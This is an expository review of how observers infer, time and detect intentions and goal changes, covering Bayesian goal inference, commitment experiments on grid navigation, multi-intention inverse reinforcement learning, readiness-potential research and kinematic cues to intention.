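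An observer without access to the agent's workings can test a set of assumptions by changing the agent's circumstances and checking whether the assumptions predict its behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Todd and Wolpin, who estimated people's preferences from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Such success is good evidence that the assumed beliefs, discounting and rewards are close enough to the truth for the purpose. But assuming that people had the opposite preferences and chose what they least wanted would have led to the same predictions, so we need other grounds for confidence that people wanted what they chose.

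## Detecting from behaviour when an intention forms or changes

The methods so far treat the agent's goal as fixed from the first observed step to the last. But people often set out before they have chosen a goal, or change their minds on the way. On the walker's street, three people could take the same four steps north: one who has chosen the café, one who has chosen the library and will turn at the end, and one who hasn't chosen yet.

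An observer can add the undecided walker to the list of hypotheses, but still can't tell from the footsteps whether the walker is undecided or set on the café. Suppose the three hypotheses are equally likely at first and the walker always takes a shortest route. A walker set on the café has to go north at each step, an undecided walker goes north to keep both options open, and a walker set on the library is equally likely to go north or east. After four steps north, the probability is 0.48 that the walker is set on the café, 0.48 that they are undecided and 0.03 that they are set on the library. An observer who hadn't considered that the walker might be undecided would give the café a probability of 0.94.

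A fifth step north is the first visible sign that the walker is going to the café. The walker may have formed that intention at that corner, two steps earlier or before setting out. Because this street has a worst-case distinctiveness of four, an intention can stay hidden for four steps even if the walker makes no effort to hide it.

### Signs of commitment

An observer can tell when people commit only in situations where committed and uncommitted agents act differently. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Intention beyond Desire*, proposed four signs of commitment: sticking with a plan after a setback, avoiding paths that might lead them to reconsider, growing more committed over time, and planning the next goal before reaching the current one. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) provided the detailed evidence in *Intention beyond desire*.

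Their participants moved a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants. The researchers asked them to arrive in as few steps as possible and offered a bonus for doing so, but did not mention intentions or commitment. They compared the participants with a program that has desires, in this report's sense, but no intentions. The program received a reward at either restaurant and recalculated at every step which move had the highest expected total reward.

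In the first experiment, the restaurants were equally far away, and each step had a 10 per cent chance of a random drift that pushed the character into a neighbouring cell. Fifty people played nine ordinary rounds and then a rigged one. As soon as the character first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the game pushed it one cell the opposite way, which left the chosen restaurant two steps further off than the alternative. Of the 50 people, 35 still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. The program never did so in 50 runs. When a random drift in the ordinary rounds left the two restaurants equally far away, people kept to their original choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the program did so half the time.

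The second experiment tested whether people avoid paths that leave a choice open, as the walker's first step north does. Cheng and colleagues used barriers to build crossroads with one closed branch, which led to a single restaurant, and one open branch, which could lead to either restaurant. Both branches were equally efficient, and the program chose each one half the time. The 20 participants reached the crossroad after different numbers of steps.

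| Steps before the crossroad | Share choosing the closed branch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

The first two figures are not reliably different from one half. In an online repeat, 31 people chose the closed branch 64 per cent of the time when the crossroad came after four steps, but only 34 per cent of the time when it came at the start. Another 30 people saw the same maps with the restaurants moved slightly so that both branches were open, and they showed no clear preference in either case. The layout of the barriers therefore doesn't explain the results.

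The third experiment was a game like Pac-Man with two dots always on the screen. When the player ate one, a new dot appeared and the uneaten one stayed. If the old and new dots were equally far away, the 20 players chose the old one about 57 per cent of the time. They also set off towards it sooner, after an average of 353 milliseconds rather than 405 for a new dot. When one dot was five steps further away than the other, players chose the further one in 17 per cent of trials if it was old and 4 per cent if it was new. They seem to have partly planned their next trip before finishing the current one.

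### What the signs reveal about timing

These results are good evidence that people don't recalculate everything at each step, but weaker evidence of a separate mental state called intention, because a reward-maximiser that found replanning tiring would also accept a two-step detour. Cheng and colleagues accept that mental effort probably explains part of the behaviour. They doubt that it explains all of it, since an empty grid takes little planning and comparing two branches at a crossroad takes effort too. They also mention a study in which children persisted like adults at age six but not at five, and those with better executive control persisted more, which suggests that persistence takes effort. But explanations based on effort and intention overlap, because Bratman thinks intentions serve partly to save effort.

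The rise from 43 to 86 per cent is an average over many trials, so it doesn't show whether any one person's commitment grows over a few steps. The average would rise just as smoothly if people made up their minds suddenly, some after one step and others after three.

The 34 per cent at the start is also ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues think that people who haven't had time to choose prefer to keep their options open. But people who picked a restaurant at once would also favour the open branch. Half of them would need it to reach their restaurant, and the other half could take either branch. If that second half chose at random, only a quarter of the whole group would take the closed branch. With two open branches they would have no preference, just as in the experiment. So the early result could come from people who have already decided or from people who are putting off the decision. Neither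 would explain the later preference for the closed branch, which requires people to avoid the open one even when it leads to the restaurant they want.

People who took longer to reveal a destination were more likely to keep to it after a push. Each extra step raised the odds of keeping to it by about 22 per cent. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that longer deliberation leads to firmer commitment. However, someone who reveals a destination late has also walked further, and may be reluctant to waste the effort.

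### An imagined observer

In a computational model of these results, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, suggest that people act as if somebody were trying to read their intentions, even when they are alone. The model works as follows:

1. Before it commits, the agent values both destinations and moves like the reward-maximising program.
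2. After each step, it applies inverse planning to its own actions and works out how likely an observer would think each destination.
3. Once the two probabilities differ by more than a threshold, it picks a destination at random, weighted by those probabilities, and ignores the reward at the other.
4. From then on, it also receives a bonus for moves that make its choice easier to recognise.

The bonus for entering a state is

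P(next state | chosen goal) / Σ P(next state | goal)

where the sum runs over both goals. With the first section's probabilities, a walker who has chosen the library would get a bonus of 0.82 for a first step east but only 0.38 for a step north, which a café-goer is even more likely to take. This is why the model prefers closed branches once it has committed.

The researchers adjusted the threshold and the weight of the bonus to fit the five percentages in the table above. The model's percentages were close to the human ones, with a typical error of 7.5 percentage points, but two adjustable numbers give a model a lot of freedom to match five. The best-fitting threshold was 0.08, so the agent commits as soon as its imagined observer gives one destination a 54% probability and the other 46%. Nothing in the model makes the agent avoid the closed branch at the very start, as participants did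 in the online repeat.

In a separate test, 60 people watched replays and guessed where the character was going. After eight steps, they gave the true destination an average probability of 73 per cent for paths that people had taken, 75 per cent for the model's paths and 66 per cent for the reward-maximiser's. People's paths were therefore easier to read than those that simply maximised reward. The result doesn't show that people imagine being watched, because someone who takes the closed branch to avoid temptation, a motive Cheng and colleagues suggest, would be just as easy to read.

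If the model is right, an agent can take its first steps before it has any intention, and then form one by interpreting those steps. So even the first revealing step doesn't prove that the agent had already decided. The next section covers measurements of brain activity before movement, which raise a similar question.

### The effect of company

*Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, a 2025 follow-up by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, repeated the rigged round with 50 people in each of four settings. It also ran an inverse-planning program on the paths from all the rounds to see how soon people's destinations became recognisable.

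| Setting | Kept to the first destination after the push | When the destination became recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% | Baseline |
| Playing beside a program they took for a person | 88% | Later |
| Playing beside another person | 92% | Later still |
| Alone in the game, with someone reading a book in the room | 86% | No detectable change |

Having someone else in the room made people more persistent but didn't change when they revealed their choice. Having another player in the game made them more persistent and also changed when they revealed their choice. Participants were told that it didn't matter if both players went to the same place, yet the players ended up at different destinations in 70 per cent of rounds with the program and 66 per cent with another person.

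Cheng and colleagues suggest that people waited to see where the other player was going before they committed. Some of the apparent delay may instead come from people who decided early and then gave way, since they look like late deciders when an observer measures how soon the final destination became clear. When a participant and the program revealed their destinations on the same step, the participant kept to the first choice in only 77 per cent of cases, compared with about 97 per cent otherwise.

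An observer in the room may therefore see more commitment than the agent would show in private. The 2023 experiment used nearly the same procedure as the private-room condition here, but found 70 per cent persistence rather than 56 per cent. With 50 people in each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Goals that can switch

Suppose the walker has taken five steps north, and the observer gives the library a probability of only 0.02. The walker then changes their mind and starts towards the library. If the observer assumes a fixed goal, the earlier steps still lower the probability given to the library.

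The usual remedy is to treat the goal as a hidden state that has a small chance of changing at each step. If b is the current belief in the library and h is the chance of a switch, the observer first allows for a switch that may have just happened:

b′ = b(1 − h) + (1 − b)h

Then Bayes' rule brings in the new step as before. Let h be 0.05, and suppose that each new step has a probability of 0.8 if the goal is the library and 0.2 if it is the café. Allowing for a switch raises the belief from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068. After the first new step it is

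0.068 × 0.8 / (0.068 × 0.8 + 0.932 × 0.2) = 0.23

The next two steps raise it further.

| Chance of a switch per step | Belief in the library after 1 new step | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed goal) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The difference grows with the observer's initial confidence. If the belief in the library had started at 0.0001, an observer who assumed a fixed goal would need seven new steps to raise it above one half. An observer who always allowed a 5 per cent chance that the goal had just changed would still need only two.

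The observer still has to choose the rate h. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) avoids a fixed rate by using a switching prior, in which the agent changes its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This probability is 0.5 at step 1, 0.05 at step 19 and 0.01 at step 99. Over a hundred steps, the observer expects about four changes, nearly half of them in the first nine steps. This suits an agent that changes goals often at first and then settles on one. It suits an agent that pursues one goal for a long time and then drops it less well, because by then the observer expects hardly any changes. The count also starts when the observer begins watching, which may be unrelated to when the agent started.

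### False alarms and late detections

An observer who is quick to notice real changes of goal will also mistake more slips for changes. Suppose the observer uses a switching chance of 0.05 and reports a change once their belief that the person is heading to the library passes one half. Starting from 0.02, that takes two library-like steps in a row. Someone who has really switched takes two such steps immediately with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and someone still going to the café does so with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Over a hundred steps, a person still going to the café is very likely to take two stray steps in a row at least once.

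Waiting until the belief passes 0.8 requires three library-like steps in a row. The chance that the next three steps cause a false alarm falls to 0.008, but every real change takes at least one more step to detect. Raising the switching chance makes detection faster but false alarms more common. If the switching chance is 0.20, a single stray step takes the belief above one half, and a café-goer takes a stray step once every five steps on average.

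No detector setting avoids both acting too early and noticing too late, so the right setting depends on how much harm each error would do. A robot that fetches a library card too early wastes a trip, whereas a car that detects a cyclist's change of direction too late may hit the cyclist. Both errors would be less likely if the agent's steps revealed more about its intention, which the observer can sometimes arrange by changing the environment, as in goal recognition design.

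An observer who can wait for the full recording has an easier task. An odd step was probably a slip if the next ten continue towards the café, and probably the start of a new plan if they head towards the library. But if the walker goes on to the library after four steps north, even the full recording won't show whether they chose it at home or at the corner.

### Giving up without a new goal

Someone who gives up on a goal may not take up another that the observer can recognise. The evidence that they have given up is often that expected actions don't happen. In plan recognition, Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman treated abandoned goals as a separate problem.

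Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the cook gave up on the soup after chopping the onion, and that a cook who still wants soup has a 30 per cent chance of working on it in any given minute. After five minutes without any work on the soup, the probability that the cook has given up rises to 40 per cent. After ten minutes, it is 80 per cent. The calculation depends on knowing how often a cook who hasn't given up would act. If the stock has to simmer for half an hour, ten idle minutes are no evidence that the cook has given up. An observer also can't tell from inactivity alone whether the cook has dropped the plan or is on the phone and will come back to it.

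### Several reward functions in one recording

The same problem arises when an observer has no list of possible goals and infers a reward function instead. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits one reward function to all of the observed behaviour. If a person goes to the café on some days and the library on others, the fitted function will be a compromise that describes neither kind of day well.

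Multi-intention IRL allows for several reward functions. In one version, each complete trip has a single intention, and the program sorts the trips into groups while inferring a reward for each group. Early methods required the number of groups to be set in advance. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that infers the number from the trips. Before taking a trip's route into account, the program gives each existing group a probability proportional to its size, and a new group a probability proportional to a constant α. If α is 1 and the other nine trips are grouped as seven to the café and two to the library, the probabilities for the tenth are 0.7 for the café group, 0.2 for the library group and 0.1 for a new group. The program then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each group's reward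 explains the route.

Sorting whole trips doesn't work when someone changes their mind halfway, because the program has to assign the trip to one of the existing groups or fit a strange new reward to it. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, review three methods that allow changes within a trip. One lets the reward drift smoothly over time. Another gives the agent a fixed set of intentions and makes the chance of switching depend only on the current intention, like the walker's 0.05, so it can't describe an agent that gives up because its frustration has been building. The third takes account of recent history by treating each sequence of recent positions as a separate state. In a maze with 127 positions, sequences of two positions give 16,129 states.

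Sheng and colleagues' own method, PRISM, uses a small recurrent neural network instead. The network keeps a running summary of everything so far and gives each intention a weight at every step. Each intention k also has its own reward function, with Boltzmann rationality as the behavioural model. PRISM combines the two to get the probability that intention k was behind step i:

P(k at step i) = weight of k × P(action | state, k) / sum of the same product over all intentions

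If the network gives the library a weight of 0.3 and the café 0.7, and the step has a probability of 0.8 if the goal is the library and 0.2 if it is the café, the library's share of the step is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. PRISM starts with rough guesses, calculates these shares for every step, retrains the network to match them, and re-estimates each goal's reward, counting each step in proportion to that goal's share of it. It repeats this until the results stop changing much.

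Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated agent that could give up. The agent headed for one corner of a 5-by-5 grid, and each barrier it met raised its chance of switching to the opposite corner by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. PRISM's estimates followed the agent's rising frustration and switched sharply after repeated setbacks, although PRISM had no information about the counter that tracked them. However, its advantage over the method with memoryless switching was small. Giving up was also easier to detect in this agent than in the cook, because this agent always had another corner to head for.

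The researchers then applied PRISM to recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours, where a port provided water at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found one reward that led the mice to the water port, one that led them back to the entrance, and one with no clear target, which the researchers called exploration. On recordings not used in training, it gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the best earlier method in the test.

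The last test used recordings of a robot arm that people had operated by remote control. The researchers sorted the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. They set the number of intentions to four, which they named approach or depart, grasp, carry, and idle. The boundaries between intentions looked sensible and were consistent across objects and settings.

### Intentions or a compact description

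Sheng and colleagues' results don't show that discrete goal switching occurs in both biological and artificial agents, although they conclude that it seems to. A method that must divide behaviour among four intentions will return up to four, whatever the agent was doing. In the robot recordings, any intentions belonged to the human operators. Approaching, grasping and carrying an object are stages of a single plan to move it, so a new segment needn't mean that anyone changed their mind.

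The quality of the fit doesn't show how many intentions there are either. The table gives the typical probability that PRISM assigned to each action, calculated from its scores on unseen recordings.

| Number of intentions allowed | Mice | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 47% | 16% |
| 3 | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 56% | 31% |
| 5 | 58% | 38% |
| 6 | 59% | 44% |

The score was still rising at six intentions. Sheng and colleagues stopped at four for the robot because further intentions captured brief gripper adjustments that they couldn't name. They chose three for the mice partly because earlier work had used three. Both choices are reasonable for a readable summary, but they depend on what the researchers find meaningful. For the mice, the boundaries between intentions also depended on the penalties the researchers set to discourage rapid switching, and different penalties produced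 different segments.

The scores may also measure how well PRISM describes moves it has already seen, rather than how well it predicts them. In the mouse experiment, the network's input at each step includes the move the mouse makes at that step. Unless the scoring withholds this move, the network can favour whichever intention explains it best, and having more intentions to choose from will improve the scores even if the mouse has only one.

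Orseau and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether explaining the behaviour requires goals at all. They compare two explanations of a path on a grid. One is an agent trying to reach one of four coloured balloons, and the other is a device that reacts by rule to whatever is in front of it, for instance by following walls. Both start with a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule gives the higher final probability to the one that makes the path more likely. The agent can still be the more probable explanation if it changes goals, provided that it does so rarely. This condition matters because an observer who allows a new goal at every step can explain any path. A higher probability for the agent only shows that goals describe the behaviour better than the rules they were compared with.

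It can be hard to tell whether a change in behaviour reflects a change of goal, as the mice show. PRISM's boundaries line up with their visits to the water port and the entrance, which suggests that the segments reflect something real. Yet a mouse with a single, unchanging reward could behave the same way. If it wants water whenever it is thirsty and the port is ready, it will go to the port, drink, wander off and come back later. An observer who leaves thirst and the port's timer out of the state will think the mouse keeps changing its goal.

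The experiments with the two restaurants suggest a better test. An experimenter could give a thirsty mouse two equally good water ports, wait until it turned towards one, and then move the mouse so that it was slightly closer to the other. A mouse that went for the nearest water would change course. If the mouse kept going to the first port, the experimenter would have some reason to think it had settled on that port and not just on getting a drink.

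## Detecting an intention in brain activity and movement

An observer who sees only a walker's path can't tell where the walker is going until the routes to the possible destinations diverge, and may never learn when the walker chose the destination. An observer who could also record the walker's brain activity, eye movements or hand movements might find out sooner. Researchers have tried this in the laboratory, mostly with much simpler choices, such as when to press a button or which of two buttons to press.

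### Activity before a movement

In 1965, Kornhuber and Deecke discovered that a slow change in voltage over the motor areas of the brain precedes movements that people make of their own accord. They measured it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and named it the readiness potential. It starts a second or more before the movement. Other brain activity largely hides it in a recording of a single movement, so researchers average the recordings of many movements (512 for the first published trace).

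In a 1983 experiment, Benjamin Libet and colleagues compared the timing of the readiness potential with people's own sense of when they decided to move. Participants moved whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. The readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, according to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*. Libet took this to mean that the brain had decided unconsciously and that awareness came later.

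Even if he was right, the signal gives an observer only a short warning that a movement is coming, without showing which one. To look for the choice itself, Soon, Brass, Heinze and Haynes (2008) had participants choose between a left and a right button inside a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain, and a program learned to tell apart the patterns of activity that preceded each choice. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that activity in the frontopolar cortex, behind the forehead, and in the parietal cortex showed which button people would choose long before they were aware of choosing. Up to five seconds before the conscious decision, activity in a movement area predicted *when* they would press. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) followed this up with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High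 Field fMRI*, and describe the frontopolar cortex as a possible origin of such choices.

Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded single neurons in the medial frontal cortex of people doing Libet's task and found a similar build-up before the reported urge, so the build-up is not an artefact of recording through the scalp. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* found activity rising in sensory and association areas, as well as motor ones, for several seconds before movements.

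### What a weak signal is worth

A decoder, meaning a program that guesses a choice from brain activity, can do reliably better than chance and still be of little use. Information theory gives a way of measuring how much an observer learns from it. If two options are equally likely, learning the answer for certain is worth one bit. A decoder that is right with probability p, whichever option the person picks, supplies

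1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

| Accuracy | Bits per guess |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

An observer who predicts a choice between two options with 60 per cent accuracy still lacks 97 per cent of the information needed to identify it. A majority vote over about 65 independent readings of the same choice would raise accuracy to 95 per cent, but readings taken a moment apart from one brain are not independent, and the person makes each choice only once.

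Such a decoder may not improve the observer's guesses. Suppose the observer knows that the walker goes to the library four days out of five. If the decoder indicates the café, the probability of the library falls from 0.80 to 0.73 by Bayes' rule, so the library is the better guess whichever place the decoder indicates.

A detector that predicts movements accurately in a balanced test can also raise mostly false alarms in real time. Suppose people wait ten seconds before each press, and a detector examines one second of brain activity at a time. It raises an alarm for 80 per cent of the seconds just before a press and for 20 per cent of the others. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, it would be 80 per cent accurate. But each press comes after nine other seconds, so on average there would be 1.8 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones per press. Only 31 per cent of the alarms would be followed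 by a press. Researchers who align their recordings by counting back from each movement already know when it happens, which an observer in real time doesn't. *Predict or classify*, a paper on decoding brain signals, calls the role of this alignment deceptive.

### A build-up without an early decision

Counting back from the movement may even create the appearance of an early decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, describe the run-up to a button press with a single number x, which stands for how close the motor system is to starting the movement. In each short time step Δt, it changes by

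Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

1. The constant drive I pushes x up. It represents the mild pressure of knowing that one is supposed to press the button at some point.
2. The leak kx pulls x back down, and pulls harder the higher x is.
3. Noise knocks x up or down at random. Here ξ is a fresh draw from a bell curve at each step, and c sets the size of the knocks.
4. When x first passes a threshold, the person commits to moving now.

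Schurger and colleagues use I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. The drive and the leak balance at x = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22, so without noise x would never reach the threshold. With noise, x typically strays about 0.1 to either side of 0.22, which is enough to take it past 0.298 eventually. Because the leak takes about 1.4 seconds to halve a fluctuation, x changes gradually, and if it is high now, it was probably fairly high a second ago.

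Suppose we let x run for hours with no threshold, mark every moment when it equals 0.298, and average the values around those moments. The average is 0.237 three seconds before, 0.249 two seconds before and 0.267 one second before. It rises smoothly even though x was only fluctuating at random, and it falls in the same way after the marked moments. If we use only the first time x reaches the threshold in each trial, the rise is steeper, because x must have stayed below the threshold until then. Researchers make the same kind of selection when they average the EEG backwards from each movement, because they leave out the occasions when the signal rose and no movement followed.

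Schurger and colleagues chose their model's drive, leak and threshold to match how long participants waited before pressing a button. With the same values, the model's average output closely matched the readiness potential of 14 people from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the press (r² = 0.96). Matching one smooth rising curve is modest evidence for the model, though nearby values fitted worse.

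A second experiment was a more demanding test. If the motor system is always drifting, it should sometimes be near the threshold by chance, and a person interrupted at such a moment should respond quickly. Thirteen people did Libet's task again, but now a click sometimes sounded at a random time, and they had to press at once. In the half-second before the click, the voltage had drifted in the direction of a readiness potential in trials with the fastest third of responses, compared with the slowest third. Participants couldn't foresee the click, so they couldn't have been preparing for it. The researchers excluded trials in which participants said the click had caught them about to move anyway, about 4 per cent of the total. Fast responses were no more common late in a trial, so a general rise in readiness doesn't explain the result.

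### Early decision or late threshold

According to the early-decision reading, the brain has decided to move by the time the readiness potential starts, whereas the late-threshold reading places the decision later, when x crosses the threshold shortly before the movement.

| Observation | Early decision | Late threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The voltage starts to change before people report an urge to move | The brain has decided, and awareness follows | A chance drift happened to end in a crossing, and people report roughly when they crossed |
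| A similar drift comes before fast responses to a random click | People often start preparing and drop it without noticing | The motor system happened to be near the threshold |
| EEG recordings become more alike across trials before self-initiated actions than before cued ones | A consistent preparation comes before each action | The model needs an extra assumption, that the noise shrinks before a movement |

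The first observation is consistent with both the early-decision account and the late-threshold account. The second is the best evidence for a late threshold, because the early-decision account can explain it only by assuming unnoticed false starts. The third suggests that something more orderly than noise happens before a movement, though preparing for an action is not the same as having decided on it.

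The model doesn't determine when the threshold crossing happens, since it fitted about as well with the crossing 100 or 200 milliseconds before the press as with 150. Schurger and colleagues chose 150 because, at about that time, activity becomes stronger on the side of the brain opposite the moving hand and the motor cortex becomes easier to excite. Their participants reported the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press on average, which would mean that awareness and decision happen at about the same time, but this match depends partly on where the researchers placed the crossing. The researchers also accept that their results show only that the readiness potential *could* reflect spontaneous activity.

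Later researchers have questioned the 2012 model's assumption that the noise at each step is independent. Fluctuations in real nervous systems are correlated over long periods, so Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, explored a version with correlated noise. Gavenas, Maoz and Schurger have since simulated spontaneous activity in simple neural networks to study where the slow ramp comes from, as Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions* describes. Other researchers avoid Libet's clock by interrupting people with a probe and asking whether they were about to act. *Probing for intentions* concludes that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. This counts against the idea that people are aware of getting ready long before they report it, but it leaves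 open whether they decide early and unconsciously or haven't yet decided.

The same question arises about choosing between left and right, where activity that predicts a choice several seconds ahead may be a decision or a slight leaning that later events can overturn. Schurger and colleagues cite work showing that noise in the brain makes judgements about a stimulus partly predictable before it appears. People can't decide what they saw before they see it, so predicting a decision better than chance doesn't show that the person has already made it.

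### How late a movement can be cancelled

If the readiness potential starts a process that can't be stopped, an observer who detects it knows that the movement will follow. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested this by having people play against a program that tried to predict their movements. *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016) gives the details.

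Once a light had been green for two seconds, participants could press a foot pedal at any time unless the light turned red. They earned points for pressing while it was green and lost points for pressing after it turned red. In the first stage, the light turned red at random. The researchers then trained a program to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of EEG before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before the start of a trial. In the later stages, the program checked the latest 1.2 seconds of EEG a hundred times a second and turned the light red when it detected a coming movement. In 40 per cent of trials, it recorded its prediction without turning the light red. Twelve people took part, but the researchers dropped two because their signals were so weak that the program did barely better than chance.

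People could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement started. So the start of the readiness potential doesn't make the movement inevitable. But people may already have decided to move by then, and changed their minds when they saw the light.

The 200 milliseconds also mark the latest that the signal can appear and still stop the movement, because a person needs time to see it and react. Schurger and colleagues' proposed threshold comes later, about 100 milliseconds before the muscles become active. A red light can therefore come too late to prevent a movement the person has not yet committed to. *Probing for Intentions*, which compares ways of timing an intention, mentions an earlier estimate of 130 milliseconds by Matsuhashi and Hallett. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of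 motor control* describes trials in which people stopped even later, after their muscles had started to contract but before they made a visible movement.

This limits what a prediction can safely be used for. A car that braked as soon as it detected the driver's intention to brake would save time, but the driver would lose the chance to change their mind. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of the group's work, notes that the point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next, and that it may be impossible to tell on a given occasion whether it has passed. It therefore advises against using a detected intention to trigger any critical action.

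In the last stage, participants knew that the computer was predicting them, and the researchers asked them to be unpredictable. A later section discusses whether people can defy a prediction they learn about, but they seem unable to do so by suppressing the readiness potential. In a later experiment, people tried to suppress it while receiving live feedback about their brain signals, and failed.

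### Choices that matter

Participants in these experiments had no reason to press at one moment rather than another. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared such arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. Eighteen people saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks of trials, the charity they chose could receive $1,000, while in others both charities would get $500 whatever they pressed.

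| | Choice with consequences | Arbitrary choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 s | 0.99 s |
| Agreement with the person's earlier ratings of the charities | 91% | 52% |
| People with a clear downward trend in voltage before the press | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

A readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was weak or absent before the choices with consequences. Maoz and colleagues think this supports the accumulator model, because when people care about the result, their preferences should drive the choice and noise should matter much less. To check whether longer response times could explain the difference, they compared the faster half of participants in the choices with consequences with the slower half in the arbitrary ones, and the pattern remained.

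The evidence that the signal is absent is weaker than the evidence that it is smaller. The first analysis was inconclusive about whether it was absent. Comparing the voltage in the last half-second before the press with its level in the half-second before that gave moderate evidence of absence, and an analysis of the voltage's slope gave clearer support. The experiment also does not show that choices with consequences lack any early trace in the brain, because it tested mainly for one signal, which researchers had originally found in people who were choosing when to move.

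The second row of the table is more useful to an observer than any of the EEG results. Maoz and colleagues asked people to rate the charities before the main experiment, and those ratings agreed with 91 per cent of the later choices that had consequences. Where a person had rated one charity much higher than the other, the figure was 99 per cent. If the two keys were equally likely, a prediction with 91 per cent accuracy would provide 0.56 bits of information, about nineteen times as much as one with 60 per cent accuracy. The ratings were also available before the trial. When people care about a choice, an observer who knows their preferences can therefore predict it earlier and more reliably than one who reads their brain activity. For arbitrary choices the ratings were nearly useless, so a brain signal may be the only advance evidence of what a person will choose.

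### Whether, which and when

These experiments make it hard to identify a single moment of decision. Participants in Libet's task agree to make one movement per trial, so they have already decided to move before the clock starts. The instructions forbid them from deciding in advance when to move. In the accumulator model, this earlier intention puts the motor system close to the threshold, and chance determines the exact moment of movement. Schurger and colleagues compare this with someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. The person will certainly drink some, but there may be no reason for reaching at one particular moment instead of half a second later.

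An observer could reasonably say that the coffee drinker decided when they put the cup there, when they crossed the threshold for reaching, or when they could no longer stop. Each answer suits a different kind of prediction. To predict whether the cup will be empty in ten minutes, an observer should look at where it stands. The motor system is useful only for predicting the next half-second.

People's ratings already favoured one charity before they saw the pair, so an observer could predict their donation in advance. But the participants had not yet formed an intention, because they didn't know which two charities they would have to compare. A preference that makes a choice predictable is not yet a commitment to it, as with the people in the last section who stuck to a restaurant after a push.

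### The purpose of a grasp

The way someone moves may reveal what they intend to do next. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the brain*, review experiments on kinematics, the detailed course of a movement in space and time. In one, people reached for the same bottle to pour from it, move it, throw it or pass it to someone. When they meant to pour, they extended their middle and ring fingers further while reaching than for the other purposes. In another, people placed the thumb and index finger higher on a bottle they were going to pour from than on one they were going to lift. The review also reports that people opened their fingers less widely and closed them faster when they were going to move an object than when they were going to hand it to someone.

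Observers can use some of these differences. In a 2011 study by Sartori and colleagues, people watched videos of someone reaching for an object in order to cooperate with a partner, compete with an opponent or act alone. They could tell the intentions apart without seeing the surroundings, and did about as well when only the arm was visible. In a related experiment by Manera and colleagues, viewers could distinguish social from individual movements when they saw only three moving points of light, at the wrist, thumb and index finger.

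These results show that movements carry information about intention and that people can use it, but they probably overstate how well people do in daily life. Sartori and colleagues selected videos that were representative of each intention, which left out ambiguous reaches. When Naish and colleagues tested whether viewers could tell if someone was about to eat a piece of food or put it down, the viewers needed to see part of what happened after the grasp. Ansuini and colleagues reply that nobody had checked whether the earlier movements in those videos differed. That is a fair criticism of the experiment, but the reaches people see in daily life may not differ either.

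People's gaze may reveal their intentions earlier than their hand movements do. *That was not what I was aiming at!* (Surendran and Wagner, 2022) mentions a system by Huang and Mutlu that predicted what people were about to ask for, using the number and length of their glances and the item they had looked at last. Its predictions were 76 per cent accurate about 1.8 seconds before people spoke.

### One movement, several intentions

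In 2005, Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod raised the more basic objection that the same movement can serve different prior intentions. A prior intention covers the whole action, such as curing a patient, and not just the next hand movement. Ansuini and colleagues discuss the problem using the example of Dr Jekyll, who picks up a scalpel to heal someone, and Mr Hyde, who picks one up to cause pain. If both grasp it the same way, an observer who sees only the hand can't tell whether the intention is to heal or to hurt.

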